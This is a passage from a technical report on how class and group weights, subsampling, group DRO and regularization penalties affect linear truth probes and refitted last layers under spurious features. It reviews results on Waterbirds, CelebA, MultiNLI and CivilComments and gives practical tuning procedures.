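$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \omega_i\,\ell_i + \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. The table shows the polarity weight divided by the truth weight at the minimum. A ratio of 0 means that the probe ignores polarity.

| Penalty $\gamma$ | Plain training | Balanced weights | Subsample without outliers |
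|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With $\gamma = 0.1$, balanced weights remove almost all of the probe's reliance on polarity. The probe leaves the two outliers almost on the boundary, where each still has a loss of about 0.69. With $\gamma = 10^{-6}$, it fits the outliers well, and weighting makes little difference. The last rows show how slowly a probe approaches the max-margin limit. Gradient descent without a penalty is similarly slow, so weights can still affect a probe if training stops early.

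### Neural networks trained to convergence

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights also lose their effect in nonlinear networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 small photographs of each, making 1,000 passes through the data with each of 17 class weightings from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the fraction of test images that the network classified as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relation between the two.

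On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, where each model's label was a majority vote over nine random starts. Agreement was 78% among networks that shared a weighting and differed only in their random start. Voting removes some noise, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the weights seem to have mattered no more than the random seed. Flipping 5% of the training labels didn't bring back the effect of the weights, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

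When BERT was fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases, the weights also stopped mattering, but only after more than 100 passes through the training data. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes. So weights lose their effect when a model is trained to convergence, and ordinary fine-tuning may stop before that happens.

An $\ell_2$ penalty with coefficient 0.001 restored part of the effect, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. This fits the explanation above, because the $\ell_2$ penalty discourages large network parameters and dropout doesn't. The explanation fits less well with a ResNet that still responded to the weights after 1,000 passes. The response disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed batch normalization, which rescales activations inside the network, and they could only speculate about the reason.

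They also created an imbalance by removing some of the cats or dogs from the training set. Removing images clearly changed the network's predictions, but weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse the change. All these experiments weighted classes, not groups. Byrd and Lipton also object that, in practice, relying on the penalty makes the effect of the weights depend on a setting that has no obvious connection to them, and that there is no principled way to choose that setting.

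### Why the max-margin probe prefers the spurious feature

The loss of weighting matters because the max-margin classifier often uses the spurious feature instead of the right one. Sagawa and colleagues explain why in their 2020 study of overparameterized models (models large enough to fit all their training data). When separating classifiers are scaled so that their smallest margin is 1, the max-margin classifier is the one with the shortest weight vector $w$. In high dimensions a probe can memorize individual examples, but each one it memorizes makes $w$ longer, so the max-margin classifier tends to memorize as few as possible.

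In the truth example, a probe that reads polarity has to memorize the 100 minority statements. Suppose the truth direction is noisy, and a probe that reads truth would have to memorize 20% of all statements, or 200. Reading polarity then requires less memorization. Subsampling leaves only 200 statements. Reading polarity still requires memorizing 100 of them, but reading truth requires memorizing only 40. In general, reading polarity requires less memorization when the truth direction fails on more than 10% of statements in the full data, or more than 50% in the subsample. This comparison counts all memorized examples equally, which is roughly how the proof works.

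Sagawa and colleagues prove that weights can lose their effect in a linear model with one real feature, one spurious feature and many dimensions of noise. If majority examples outnumber minority examples by at least 2,000 to 1 and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the real one, the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of some group. A reweighted classifier without the noise dimensions misclassifies less than a quarter of every group. Most datasets are far less imbalanced, but the paper's simulations show the same pattern at 9 to 1.

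In one of their experiments, which is close to probing, they passed the Waterbirds images through a frozen ResNet-18 trained on general photographs, applied random projections to its features, and fitted logistic regression with balanced weights and no regularization penalty. With 90 projections, the worst-group error was 26.6%. Models with enough projections to fit the training set perfectly had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%.

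Among whole networks of different widths trained on CelebA, the narrowest weighted network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, and the error rose above 60% in networks wide enough to fit all the training data. With subsampling, wider networks did better instead. An overparameterized network trained on a subsample of only 3.4% of CelebA reached a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The narrow weighted network had an average error of 11.3%, so subsampling lowered the worst-group error without raising the average error.

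Sagawa and colleagues varied the $\ell_2$ penalty from $10^{-9}$ to $10^2$ in logistic regression with 10,000 random features. Plain training did poorly at every strength, and subsampling did reasonably well at most of them. Weighting did well only with a strong penalty, which lowered average accuracy and kept the model from fitting all of its training data. In separate runs, a fixed penalty of 0.1 improved large weighted models on CelebA and synthetic data, but they still did worse than small ones.

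Larger models don't always predict worse for minority groups. Maity and colleagues studied regression where the outcome depends on the features differently in each group, and found that adding random features generally improved predictions for the minority. But they studied unweighted training, so this result doesn't show that weights work in large models. For ordinary linear regression, which is closer to a probe on raw activations, they found that overparameterization made minority predictions worse when the signal was strong.

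### When discarding data helps

In the two-dimensional example, subsampling helped only because it removed outliers. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) study when a larger group contains such outliers. They start from the max-margin boundary, which lies halfway between the convex hulls of the two classes. A class's convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all its points. With a single feature, the boundary is halfway between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one.

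Suppose 450 negative examples are centred at $-3$ and 50 positive examples at $+3$, both with a normal distribution of standard deviation 1. On average, the most extreme of 450 draws lies about 3.0 from the centre and the most extreme of 50 draws about 2.25. The negative class then reaches about 0 and the positive class about 0.75, which puts the boundary midway between them, near 0.38, too close to the rare class. Subsampling the negatives to 50 moves the boundary back to about 0 and reduces the error on the positive class from about 0.4% to 0.1%.

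If the examples are instead uniformly distributed over an interval, the extremes barely depend on the number of draws. For intervals of length 1, the same imbalance shifts the boundary by only 0.009, so discarding data gains nothing. The benefit of discarding data depends on whether the extremes keep moving outward as a group grows, as they do for normal distributions.

When groups rather than classes are imbalanced, the extremes change the direction of $w$ instead of the constant. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that if the majority's extremes lie beyond the minority's by more than twice the distance the spurious feature shifts a group's centre, plus some slack, the max-margin classifier converges to the one it would learn without any minority examples. Subsampling then has a lower worst-group error. With groups of 450 and 50, the extremes differ by about 0.75 standard deviations, so the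 theorem covers only spurious features that shift the activations by less than about 0.38 standard deviations. With a stronger feature, the boundary can still tilt part of the way toward the majority-only classifier.

They say the theory applies best in low to moderate dimensions, so a probe with 4,096 dimensions is probably outside its range, and the memorization argument is a better guide there. They also tested the idea on refitted last layers, using only the four principal components that explained about 99% of the variance in a fine-tuned ResNet-50's features. Plain training on these components reached a worst-group accuracy of 66% on Waterbirds and 40% on CelebA, compared with 89% and 83% after subsampling. Balancing therefore matters even in four dimensions, but the comparison didn't include a weighted classifier, so the experiment doesn't establish that discarding data was necessary.

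### Losses that respond to weights without a penalty

Wang and colleagues argue that the fault lies with the logistic loss and not with overparameterization. They replace its exponential tail with a polynomial one, so that the loss at a large margin is about $1/m^{\alpha}$ for some positive $\alpha$. For a probe scaled up by $c$, a weight then has a different effect:

$$\frac{\omega}{(c\,m)^{\alpha}} = \frac{1}{\left(c\,m\,\omega^{-1/\alpha}\right)^{\alpha}}$$

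The example weight $\omega$ divides the margin by $\omega^{1/\alpha}$, a factor that does not change as $c$ grows. In the two-dimensional example with $\alpha = 1$ and no penalty, the ratio of the polarity weight to the truth weight tends to 0.35 with equal example weights and to 0.11 with balanced ones. Under the logistic loss, the ratio tends to 1 in both cases.

For class imbalance, they also prove that weights should sometimes be much larger than the usual ones. In their model, the right weight for the rare class is about the cube of the imbalance ratio, or 729 for a ratio of 9. Under the same assumptions, the max-margin classifier has an error of at least one eighth once the imbalance is severe enough. The proof assumes the number of dimensions grows faster than the cube of the number of examples. With 1,000 statements, that means about a billion dimensions, so the cube is not a suitable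 rule for probes.

In their experiments with whole networks trained beyond the point of 100% training accuracy, balanced weights helped with the polynomial loss but did little with cross-entropy, which is the logistic loss for any number of classes. One dataset was a 2% sample of CelebA with groups of 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33 images. Squaring the weights further raised accuracy with the polynomial loss. The polynomial loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 points of test accuracy, but they also found that cross-entropy on a subsample was a strong baseline.

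Another approach is to require a larger margin from minority examples. Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, study the loss

$$\omega_g \log\left(1 + e^{\,\iota_g - \Delta_g m}\right)$$

where $\omega_g$ is an ordinary weight, $\iota_g$ is a constant added for group $g$, and $\Delta_g$ multiplies the margin. They prove that on separable data $\omega_g$ and $\iota_g$ have no influence on the limiting linear classifier. At a large margin the added constant is equivalent to a weight of $e^{\iota_g}$, so it vanishes in the same way. The multiplier does have an influence. If the minority's $\Delta$ is a third of the majority's, the limiting classifier requires a margin three times as large from minority examples.

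In the two-dimensional example, the ratio of the polarity weight to the truth weight converges to $2/(1+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the ratio of the minority margin to the majority margin. The limit is 1 for equal margins, 0.5 for $\delta = 3$ and 0.2 for $\delta = 9$. Increasing $\delta$ reduces the reliance on polarity but cannot remove it, because the outliers still have to lie on the correct side.

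At the start of training, when all scores are near zero, a small multiplier for the minority shrinks the gradients of minority examples, which is the same as giving them a small weight. Kini and colleagues counteract this by combining the multiplier with the added constant. When they trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds for 300 passes, final worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with plain training, 75.4% with the multiplier alone, and 76.7% with the combination.

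The best size for the multiplier is less certain. *Importance Tempering* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2022) derives an error bound for class imbalance that is lowest when each multiplier is proportional to the square root of the class size. For a ratio of 9 to 1, this gives $\delta = 3$. In the paper's tests on image networks with an imbalance of 100 to 1, an exponent of about 0.5 also gave the best results. On CIFAR-10, multipliers raised the accuracy of the worst class from 21.5% to 57.2%. But the best multipliers for a spurious feature differed from those for class imbalance, so the square root is only a starting point for a truth probe.

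### Why group DRO needs regularization

Group DRO adapts its weights during training, so one might hope they would keep their effect. It starts with equal group weights $q_g$. At each iteration, it multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

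The polarity-only probe has a loss of 0.105 on the majority groups and 2.303 on the minority groups. If these losses stayed fixed and $\eta$ were 0.01, each minority weight would be nine times each majority weight after 100 updates (0.45 against 0.05). In practice the probe changes during training, and the weights shift more slowly as the minority losses fall.

Group weights lose their effect once the model fits every group. If the losses are 0.001 on the minority groups and 0.0001 on the majority groups, the same change in the weights would take about 244,000 updates. Changing the weights would also achieve little, since the largest group loss is already close to zero. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier result that a model with zero loss on all the training data minimizes every reweighted version of a convex loss, even when an adversary chooses the weights.

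*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends this kind of argument to weights that change during training. In one of its proofs, each example's weight approaches a fixed positive value, and the training loss still falls to zero. Adaptive weights alone therefore don't keep a model from fitting every example. A penalty does so only if it is strong enough to hold the loss well above zero. In the table of penalties above, $\gamma = 10^{-6}$ is too weak to do this, so the weights have little effect.

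Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO and weighting both reduced worst-group error in strongly regularized networks, but neither helped standard networks that reached zero training error. Early stopping can serve the same purpose as a penalty, because it ends training before the margins become large. Wang and colleagues found that early stopping improved test accuracy for both weighted cross-entropy and their polynomial loss. Group DRO can still help after long training, though. In the Waterbirds experiment of Kini and colleagues, it reached 75.2% after 300 passes, 7 points above plain training, and 79.9% when combined with the multiplier.

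### Choosing the penalty

For a probe, the simplest remedy is logistic regression with balanced weights, tuning the penalty with the weights in place. The best penalty for unweighted training usually works badly for weighted training. Sagawa and colleagues found that nearly unregularized models had the best average accuracy, whereas weighted models needed a strong penalty for good worst-group accuracy. Someone who tunes the penalty on average accuracy and then adds weights could easily conclude that weighting doesn't work.

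A reasonable procedure for the truth example is as follows.

1. Put the activations on one fixed scale before any fitting. Activations ten times as large need weights only a tenth as large, which makes the same penalty 100 times weaker.
2. Compute the balanced weights $n/(G\,n_g)$.
3. Fit the probe at many penalties, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. The range from $10^{-9}$ to $10^2$ that Sagawa and colleagues used is a sensible first choice.
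4. Keep the penalty with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out data. If it lies at the end of the range, extend the range.
5. If the upweighting factor is also tunable, repeat the search for each factor. Five factors and twelve penalties make 60 fits, which is cheap for a linear probe on stored activations.

If the training loss at the chosen penalty is close to zero, the weights probably have little influence, and removing them will barely change the probe. A solver that stops after a fixed number of iterations can hide this, because with a very weak penalty the result depends on when the solver stops. For the same reason, probes and refitted last layers may in practice stop far from the max-margin solution. Whitening, which rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, also changes which features a given penalty favours.

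Comparisons between weighting and subsampling contain a trap. The objective above averages the loss over examples. Some libraries add up the losses instead and minimize

$$C\sum_i \omega_i\,\ell_i + \frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

In scikit-learn's logistic regression, the parameter $C$ multiplies the sum of the weighted losses. This objective gives the same probe as the weighted average loss with an L2 penalty of strength $\gamma$ when $C = 1/(\gamma W)$, where $W$ is the sum of the weights. If $C$ stays fixed while subsampling cuts 1,000 statements to 200, the penalty becomes five times as strong relative to the data term. At the default of $C = 1$, $\gamma$ rises from 0.001 to 0.005.

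| Training set for the truth example | Sum of weights | $C$ equivalent to $\gamma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| All statements, equal weights | 1,000 | 0.010 |
| All statements, weights 0.56 and 5 | 1,000 | 0.010 |
| All statements, weights 1 and 9 | 1,800 | 0.0056 |
| All statements, weights equal to 1 divided by the group's share | 4,000 | 0.0025 |
| Subsample, equal weights | 200 | 0.050 |

The weights in the fourth row come from the formula of Sagawa and colleagues, so a penalty value from their paper is effectively four times weaker than the same value used with weights that add up to $n$.

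Comparing the methods at one fixed $C$ therefore changes both the balance of the data and the strength of the penalty. If the subsampled probe does better, the stronger penalty may be the reason. Converting $C$ with the formula removes the difference in scale, but the best penalty can still differ between 200 statements and 1,000, so each method needs its own search. You can find out which convention a library follows by fitting a probe, duplicating every example and fitting it again with the same setting. If the probe's weights change by more than the solver's tolerance, the library adds up the losses.

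## How far to rebalance when the minority group is small

Balanced weights make the training loss an unbiased estimate of the loss on a test set with equal groups. But if a minority group has only a few dozen examples, noise in that estimate can do more harm than some leftover imbalance would. The best target may then lie between the training set's proportions and full balance.

### The trade-off in linear regression

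Holstege and colleagues derived the best compromise for a simple regression in their 2024 paper on importance weighting. The data contain a minority (group 1) and a majority (group 0), and an example in group $g$ has the outcome

$$y = \beta \cdot x + a_g + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is a vector of $d$ independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, $\beta$ contains the slopes that both groups share, $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the intercepts of the two groups, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The fitted model has only one intercept, so it can't match both $a_1$ and $a_0$.

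Let $p_{\text{tr}}$ be the minority's share of the $n$ training examples and $p_{\text{te}}$ its share of the test distribution. The experimenter chooses $p$, the minority's share of the total training weight. Plain training sets $p = p_{\text{tr}}$, and ordinary reweighting sets $p = p_{\text{te}}$.

The fitted intercept ends up near $p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0$. With $D = a_1 - a_0$ for the gap between the intercepts, it is off by $(1-p)D$ for minority examples and by $pD$ for majority examples. Squaring these errors, averaging them over the test distribution and collecting terms gives the bias term

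$$B^2 = D^2\left[(p - p_{\text{te}})^2 + p_{\text{te}}(1-p_{\text{te}})\right]$$

which is smallest at $p = p_{\text{te}}$. The variance term measures how much the fitted model changes from one training sample to the next. It is the earlier expression $\sigma^2(d+1)/N_{\text{eff}}$, written out for any minority weight $p$:

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n}\left[1 + \frac{(p - p_{\text{tr}})^2}{p_{\text{tr}}(1-p_{\text{tr}})}\right]$$

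It is smallest at $p = p_{\text{tr}}$, where every example has the same weight. The expected squared error is approximately $B^2 + V + \sigma^2$, and setting its derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives the optimal minority weight:

$$p^* = \frac{p_{\text{te}} + \eta\,p_{\text{tr}}}{1+\eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{d+1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{D^2\,p_{\text{tr}}(1-p_{\text{tr}})}$$

$\eta$ measures the error from noise relative to the error from imbalance. It grows with the noise and the number of features, and it shrinks with more training examples, a larger gap between the intercepts or a larger minority. The optimum lies a fraction $1/(1+\eta)$ of the way from the training share to the test share, so full balance is optimal only as the amount of data goes to infinity.

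With 20 features, unit noise, an intercept gap of 1, a 10% minority and a balanced test set, $\eta = 21/(0.09\,n)$. The table gives the optimum and $B^2 + V$, the part of the error that depends on the weights, for three training set sizes.

| $n$ | $\eta$ | $p^*$ | Equivalent factor $\lambda$ | Error, plain training | Error at $p^*$ | Error, full balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.17 | 0.28 | 3.6 | 0.515 | 0.441 | 0.542 |
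| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 6.6 | 0.431 | 0.301 | 0.308 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 8.4 | 0.414 | 0.261 | 0.262 |

With 1,000 examples, full balancing is nearly as good as the optimum, but with 200 examples, 20 of them from the minority, it is worse than no balancing. Plain training and full balancing perform equally well at $\eta = 1$, which here means about 233 examples.

These errors are averages over a balanced test set, and the weight that minimizes the average can be worse for the minority. In this model the minority's own error is $(1-p)^2D^2 + V$. With 200 examples, it is 0.66 at $p^* = 0.28$, the best weight for the average, and 0.54 at full balance. If we instead minimize the larger of the two group errors, full balance remains the best choice down to about 187 examples, so partial balancing helps the worst group only below that size.

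The formula assumes many more examples than features, but the truth example has 4,096 dimensions and only 1,000 statements. With the same noise and gap, the formula would give $\eta \approx 46$ and $p^* \approx 0.11$, which is almost plain training. That value of $p^*$ means little, because the derivation replaces the covariance of the training features with its large-sample value and includes no regularization penalty. The model also predicts a number with squared error instead of classifying, and its groups differ only in their intercepts, whereas polarity in the truth example can lead the probe to put weight on the wrong direction. The formula is therefore useful for showing that smaller samples and more noise favour less balancing, but not for choosing $p^*$ for a probe.

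### Learning the group weights

In practice nobody knows $\sigma^2$ or the gap, so Holstege and colleagues estimate good weights from held-out data. Their procedure uses one weight per group. For a refitted last layer, it works as follows.

1. Split the examples into a training part and a validation part, both with group labels.
2. Start with group weights based on the group frequencies and fit the last layer with them.
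3. Measure the validation loss with the groups balanced, and compute how it would change if each group's training weight rose slightly.
4. Multiply each weight by an exponential factor that raises it if the change would lower the loss and reduces it otherwise. Rescale the weights to sum to 1.
5. Refit the last layer and repeat from the third step, 100 or 200 times. Keep the weights with the lowest validation loss.

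The third step avoids retraining for every possible change. The gradient of the training loss is zero at the fitted solution, and it must stay zero after a small change in the weights on the training examples. This condition determines how far the solution moves, but calculating the movement requires inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. That is practical for a last layer but takes a lot of computation for a whole network.

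The same idea works for subsampling. The procedure keeps all of the smallest group and learns what fraction of each larger group to keep. For group DRO, it uses the worst-group loss on validation data to choose only the few group weights, and fits the last-layer coefficients by minimizing an ordinary weighted loss. Holstege and colleagues expect this to overfit less than fitting every coefficient directly to the worst-group loss.

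The comparison of learned and standard weights covers five methods on three datasets, 15 cases in all. Each case used the last layer of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 or BERT and was run five times. The table shows the change in accuracy from learning the weights, in percentage points, first for the average of the group accuracies and then for worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI (two labels) |
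|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | +1.1 / +2.9 | +0.2 / +1.3 | +0.3 / +4.0 |
| Subsampling | +0.8 / +3.6 | +0.1 / −4.3 | +0.2 / +1.1 |
| Deep feature reweighting | +0.4 / +1.7 | 0.0 / +0.2 | +0.4 / +1.5 |
| Group DRO | +1.1 / +4.2 | +1.6 / +4.3 | −0.1 / +0.7 |
| Just Train Twice | +2.9 / +5.6 | −0.3 / −3.7 | +0.3 / +3.8 |

The weights were meant to improve the average for the first three methods, and the worst group for group DRO and Just Train Twice. On the intended measure, 12 of the 15 cases improved at the 10% significance level and 8 at the 5% level. The largest gain was 5.61 points, for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds. The 10% level is lenient and the tests were one-sided, but chance alone would produce only one or two significant results at that level. Most of the improvements in the average are below a point, though. With subsampling on CelebA, the average stayed about the same while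 the worst group lost 4.3 points, which is the danger that the regression model predicts.

The comparison probably understates the gains from learned weights a little, because Holstege and colleagues tuned the penalty for the standard weights and reused it for the learned ones. They used an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. On Waterbirds, accuracy varied less with the strength of this penalty when the weights were learned. They attribute this to better weights making up for a poor choice of penalty, which makes sense if the weights and the penalty both control variance. A probe builder who has already tuned the penalty carefully may therefore gain less from tuning the weights.

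Waterbirds has the smallest groups of the three datasets, and most of its gains were larger than those on CelebA. To test the role of size, Holstege and colleagues shrank the CelebA training and validation sets together and repeated the comparison for reweighting. The gain from learned weights peaked at about 10% of the data, or roughly 16,000 training images, including about 140 of blond men. It was smaller at 5%, probably because the validation set became too small to choose weights reliably. If the validation set had the same group proportions as the training set, it would contain only eight or nine blond men at that size. So learned weights are most useful when the dataset is small but the validation set is still large enough to choose them reliably.

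### A grid of partial weights

For a probe with few groups, a grid search can replace the gradient procedure. The experimenter picks several minority shares between the training proportion and full balance, fits a probe for each, and compares the probes on held-out data. In the truth example, where the minority groups make up 100 of the 1,000 statements, the grid could look like this.

| Minority share of the total weight | Factor $\lambda$ for reweighting | Statements kept per majority group for subsampling | Total kept |
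|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (plain training) | 1 | 450 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 2.25 | 200 | 500 |
| 30% | 3.9 | 117 | 334 |
| 40% | 6 | 75 | 250 |
| 50% (full balance) | 9 | 50 | 200 |
| 60% | 13.5 | 33 | 166 |

The last row gives the minority groups more than a balanced share. This is never optimal under the regression formula, but it can help if those groups are harder to classify. As with any change of weights, the penalty needs to be tuned separately for each share.

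The size of the held-out set limits how many minority shares are worth trying. If the experimenter holds out a fifth of the data in the truth example, each minority group has 10 held-out statements, and one error changes its accuracy by 10 points. Among dozens of settings, the one with the highest worst-group accuracy would then be mostly a matter of luck. Four or five shares are plenty, and each group's mean loss is a finer measure than its accuracy. If neighbouring shares score about the same, full balance is a sensible default for worst-group accuracy, given what the regression model implies about the minority's error.

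### Whether the best ratio is the same everywhere

Several studies have searched for the best ratio directly, and they don't agree on one. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modelled the loss on group $g$ as

$$\text{loss}_g \approx \frac{c_g}{n_g^{\,k}} + (\text{a term that shrinks with } n) + \text{a constant}$$

where $c_g$ measures how much the group depends on its own data and $k$ how quickly more of that data helps. If the group makes up a share $\gamma_g$ of the population, the share of the training set that minimizes the population's average loss is

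$$\alpha_g^* = \frac{(\gamma_g c_g)^{1/(k+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h c_h)^{1/(k+1)}}$$

With $k = 1$ and equal $c_g$, a group that makes up 10% of the population should make up 25% of the training set. So a small group should get more than its population share even when only the average matters. If two groups count equally but one has a $c_g$ four times as large, that group should get two thirds of the data. Equal shares are optimal for a balanced target only when the groups depend equally on their own data.

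Rolf and colleagues then trained models on five datasets, holding the total size fixed and varying the share of one group from 0 to 100%. The models were image networks, random forests and one logistic regression, and none was a probe on activations. The population loss was nearly flat over a wide middle range of shares. On a small image task, it rose sharply only when one group's share fell below 10% or exceeded 80%. The losses of the individual groups changed much more, so the population loss alone would have hidden most of the effect of changing the shares.

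They also tested importance weighting at each ratio. It helped most when one group was very small, and its advantage faded as the ratio approached the optimum. It had little effect on the random forests, and it increased the loss of the logistic regression, which predicted star ratings for reviews of history and fantasy books. Of the five models, the logistic regression is the closest to a probe. Its fitted loss on a group depended more on the total number of reviews than on the number from that group, so each group's reviews were very useful for predicting the other's ratings, and weighting mainly added noise.

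Rolf and colleagues fitted loss curves to a small pilot sample of the book reviews, with 2,500 reviews per genre, and used the curves to estimate the best ratio. On average, this ratio gave a lower worst-group loss than equal shares or population shares. But the suggested share for a new training set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost 0 to 82% across ten pilot samples. Since the estimate was this unstable with 5,000 examples, the method is not realistic for a dataset of a few hundred statements.

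Their sweeps hold the total fixed while raising the minority share, which means replacing majority examples with new minority ones. Many probe builders can't do that. With only 50 statements in each minority group, they can either weight those statements more heavily or discard majority statements. Collecting new data is better when possible. Rolf and colleagues prove that, for a fixed sample size and objective, sampling the groups in the right proportions estimates the loss with less variance than sampling them in the wrong proportions and correcting with weights.

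In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) learned a weight for every example instead of one per group. They trained a network without group labels on 90% of its training set, then refitted the last layer on the other 10%, adjusting each example's weight according to how it would affect the worst-group loss on a small set with group labels. In the best models on the four standard benchmarks, the minority groups' total weight rose, but the groups did not end up with equal totals. Some majority groups kept or even gained weight.

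| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned example weights | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting (groups balanced) | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The learned weights did better on the two text datasets, tied on Waterbirds and did worse on CelebA. The improvement can't be credited to the unequal totals alone, because the weights also varied widely within each group and the two methods refitted the last layer on different data. When Qiao and colleagues corrupted up to 40% of the class labels in the refitting data, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because mislabelled minority examples received weights near zero. Balanced weights would have given those examples the same large weight as correctly labelled ones. For a probe with 50 minority statements, checking their labels by hand may help more than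 fine-tuning the ratio.

Hill and colleagues refitted last layers on data with different group ratios, keeping the amount of data constant. Refitting improved on the original network only when the refitting data were better balanced than the original training data. They note that exactly equal groups may not give the highest worst-group accuracy but often come close.

### Groups that lie far apart in the representation

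In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied when the ratio matters at all, using coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. They trained a base model for each dataset on a random subset, then fine-tuned it on 11 further datasets of equal size in which the share of one subgroup rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. They defined the subgroups by an attribute alone, such as sex, age or the source of an image, whereas the groups in this report combine the attribute with the label.

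For each attribute, Alloula and colleagues fitted a straight line to a subgroup's accuracy as a function of its share in the fine-tuning data. Across the three real-world datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. At a slope of 0.14, raising a subgroup's share from 10% to 50% adds about 5.6 points to its accuracy. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not fine-tuning had included any. The skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when fine-tuning had included none of them.

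The usual explanations didn't predict these differences. A subgroup's sensitivity to its share had no consistent relation to how rare it had been in the base model's training data, how badly the base model did on it, or how imbalanced its classes were. For example, patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the X-ray model's original training data, yet extra examples of them did not reduce their loss. (Alloula and colleagues also cite causal analyses of conditions under which balancing cannot help.)

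Instead, they propose that the ratio matters when the model's representation separates the subgroups, and report that sensitivity to the ratio correlates with that separation. Their theorem measures separation by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same region. If this distance is small between the subgroups within each label, then changing the subgroup proportions in the data used to fit the last layer can't change the subgroup accuracies much.

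The truth example shows why. A linear probe divides activation space into a region labelled true and a region labelled false. Suppose that among true statements, the distributions of affirmative and negated ones are within 0.05 of each other. Then for any probe, the two groups' probabilities of landing in the true region differ by at most 5 points, so changing the groups' proportions cannot favour one over the other by more than that. This is close to Chatterji and colleagues' result that majority examples can stand in for minority ones when the groups overlap.

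The theorem covers only the last layer of a two-label classifier with frozen features, so it applies to a probe but not to the fine-tuned models in the experiments. A small distance guarantees low sensitivity to the ratio, but a large distance shows only that the ratio could matter. Nobody can estimate the distance accurately from 50 statements in 4,096 dimensions.

We can get a lower bound on the distance, however, by fitting a linear probe for polarity on true statements only and testing it on equal numbers of held-out affirmative and negated ones. An accuracy of $A$ implies a distance of at least $2A - 1$, so 90% accuracy implies at least 0.8. The probe will often be very accurate, because in the approximation of Bürger and colleagues, affirmative and negated true statements differ by $2t_P$ in activation space. The theorem is then no reassurance, and a search over partial weights is worthwhile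 because it takes little compute.

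## Which approaches held up on the benchmarks

Published scores for the same method on the same benchmark can differ by tens of points. Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% for plain training on CelebA. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues later measured 79.7% with the same kind of network, after tuning its settings and stopping training at the best point. That difference of almost 39 points is larger than any gain from balancing in the later study. A balancing method can therefore look strong only because its inventors tuned it and left plain training at its default settings, so comparisons are most reliable when every method is tuned equally.

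### Whole networks with equal tuning

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues ran such a comparison in 2021, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on the two image benchmarks and a BERT on the two text benchmarks. For each method and dataset, they drew 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay (which works much like the $\ell_2$ penalty) and batch size, and ran each combination five times. For Just Train Twice, the 50 combinations also varied two more settings. They kept the combination and the point in training with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, so every method, including plain training, used group labels for selection.

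The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, averaged over the five runs. "By class" means the method balanced only the labels. For the last column, models were chosen only from networks with weak weight decay ($10^{-4}$) and no early stopping.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average | Average without regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.3 | 67.6 | 73.5 | 64.1 |
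| Just Train Twice | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.8 | 67.5 | 74.1 | 64.2 |
| Subsampling by class | 82.4 | 79.9 | 51.2 | 64.9 | 69.6 | 61.1 |
| Upsampling by class | 86.1 | 82.9 | 67.5 | 68.0 | 76.2 | 69.7 |
| Subsampling by group | 89.1 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 68.9 | 78.8 | 77.3 |
| Upsampling by group | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 | 69.6 | 78.4 | 66.4 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 69.9 | 78.0 | 80.5 | 70.2 |

With full tuning, balancing the groups improves on plain training by about 5 points on average, and subsampling and upsampling perform about equally well. MultiNLI gives a rough idea of the noise. Its classes are almost equal in size, so subsampling by class discards only 309 of its 206,175 examples and is nearly the same as plain training, yet it scored 2.7 points lower. Differences of that size can come from the random search and random seeds alone, and group subsampling and group upsampling differ by at most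 1.5 points on every dataset.

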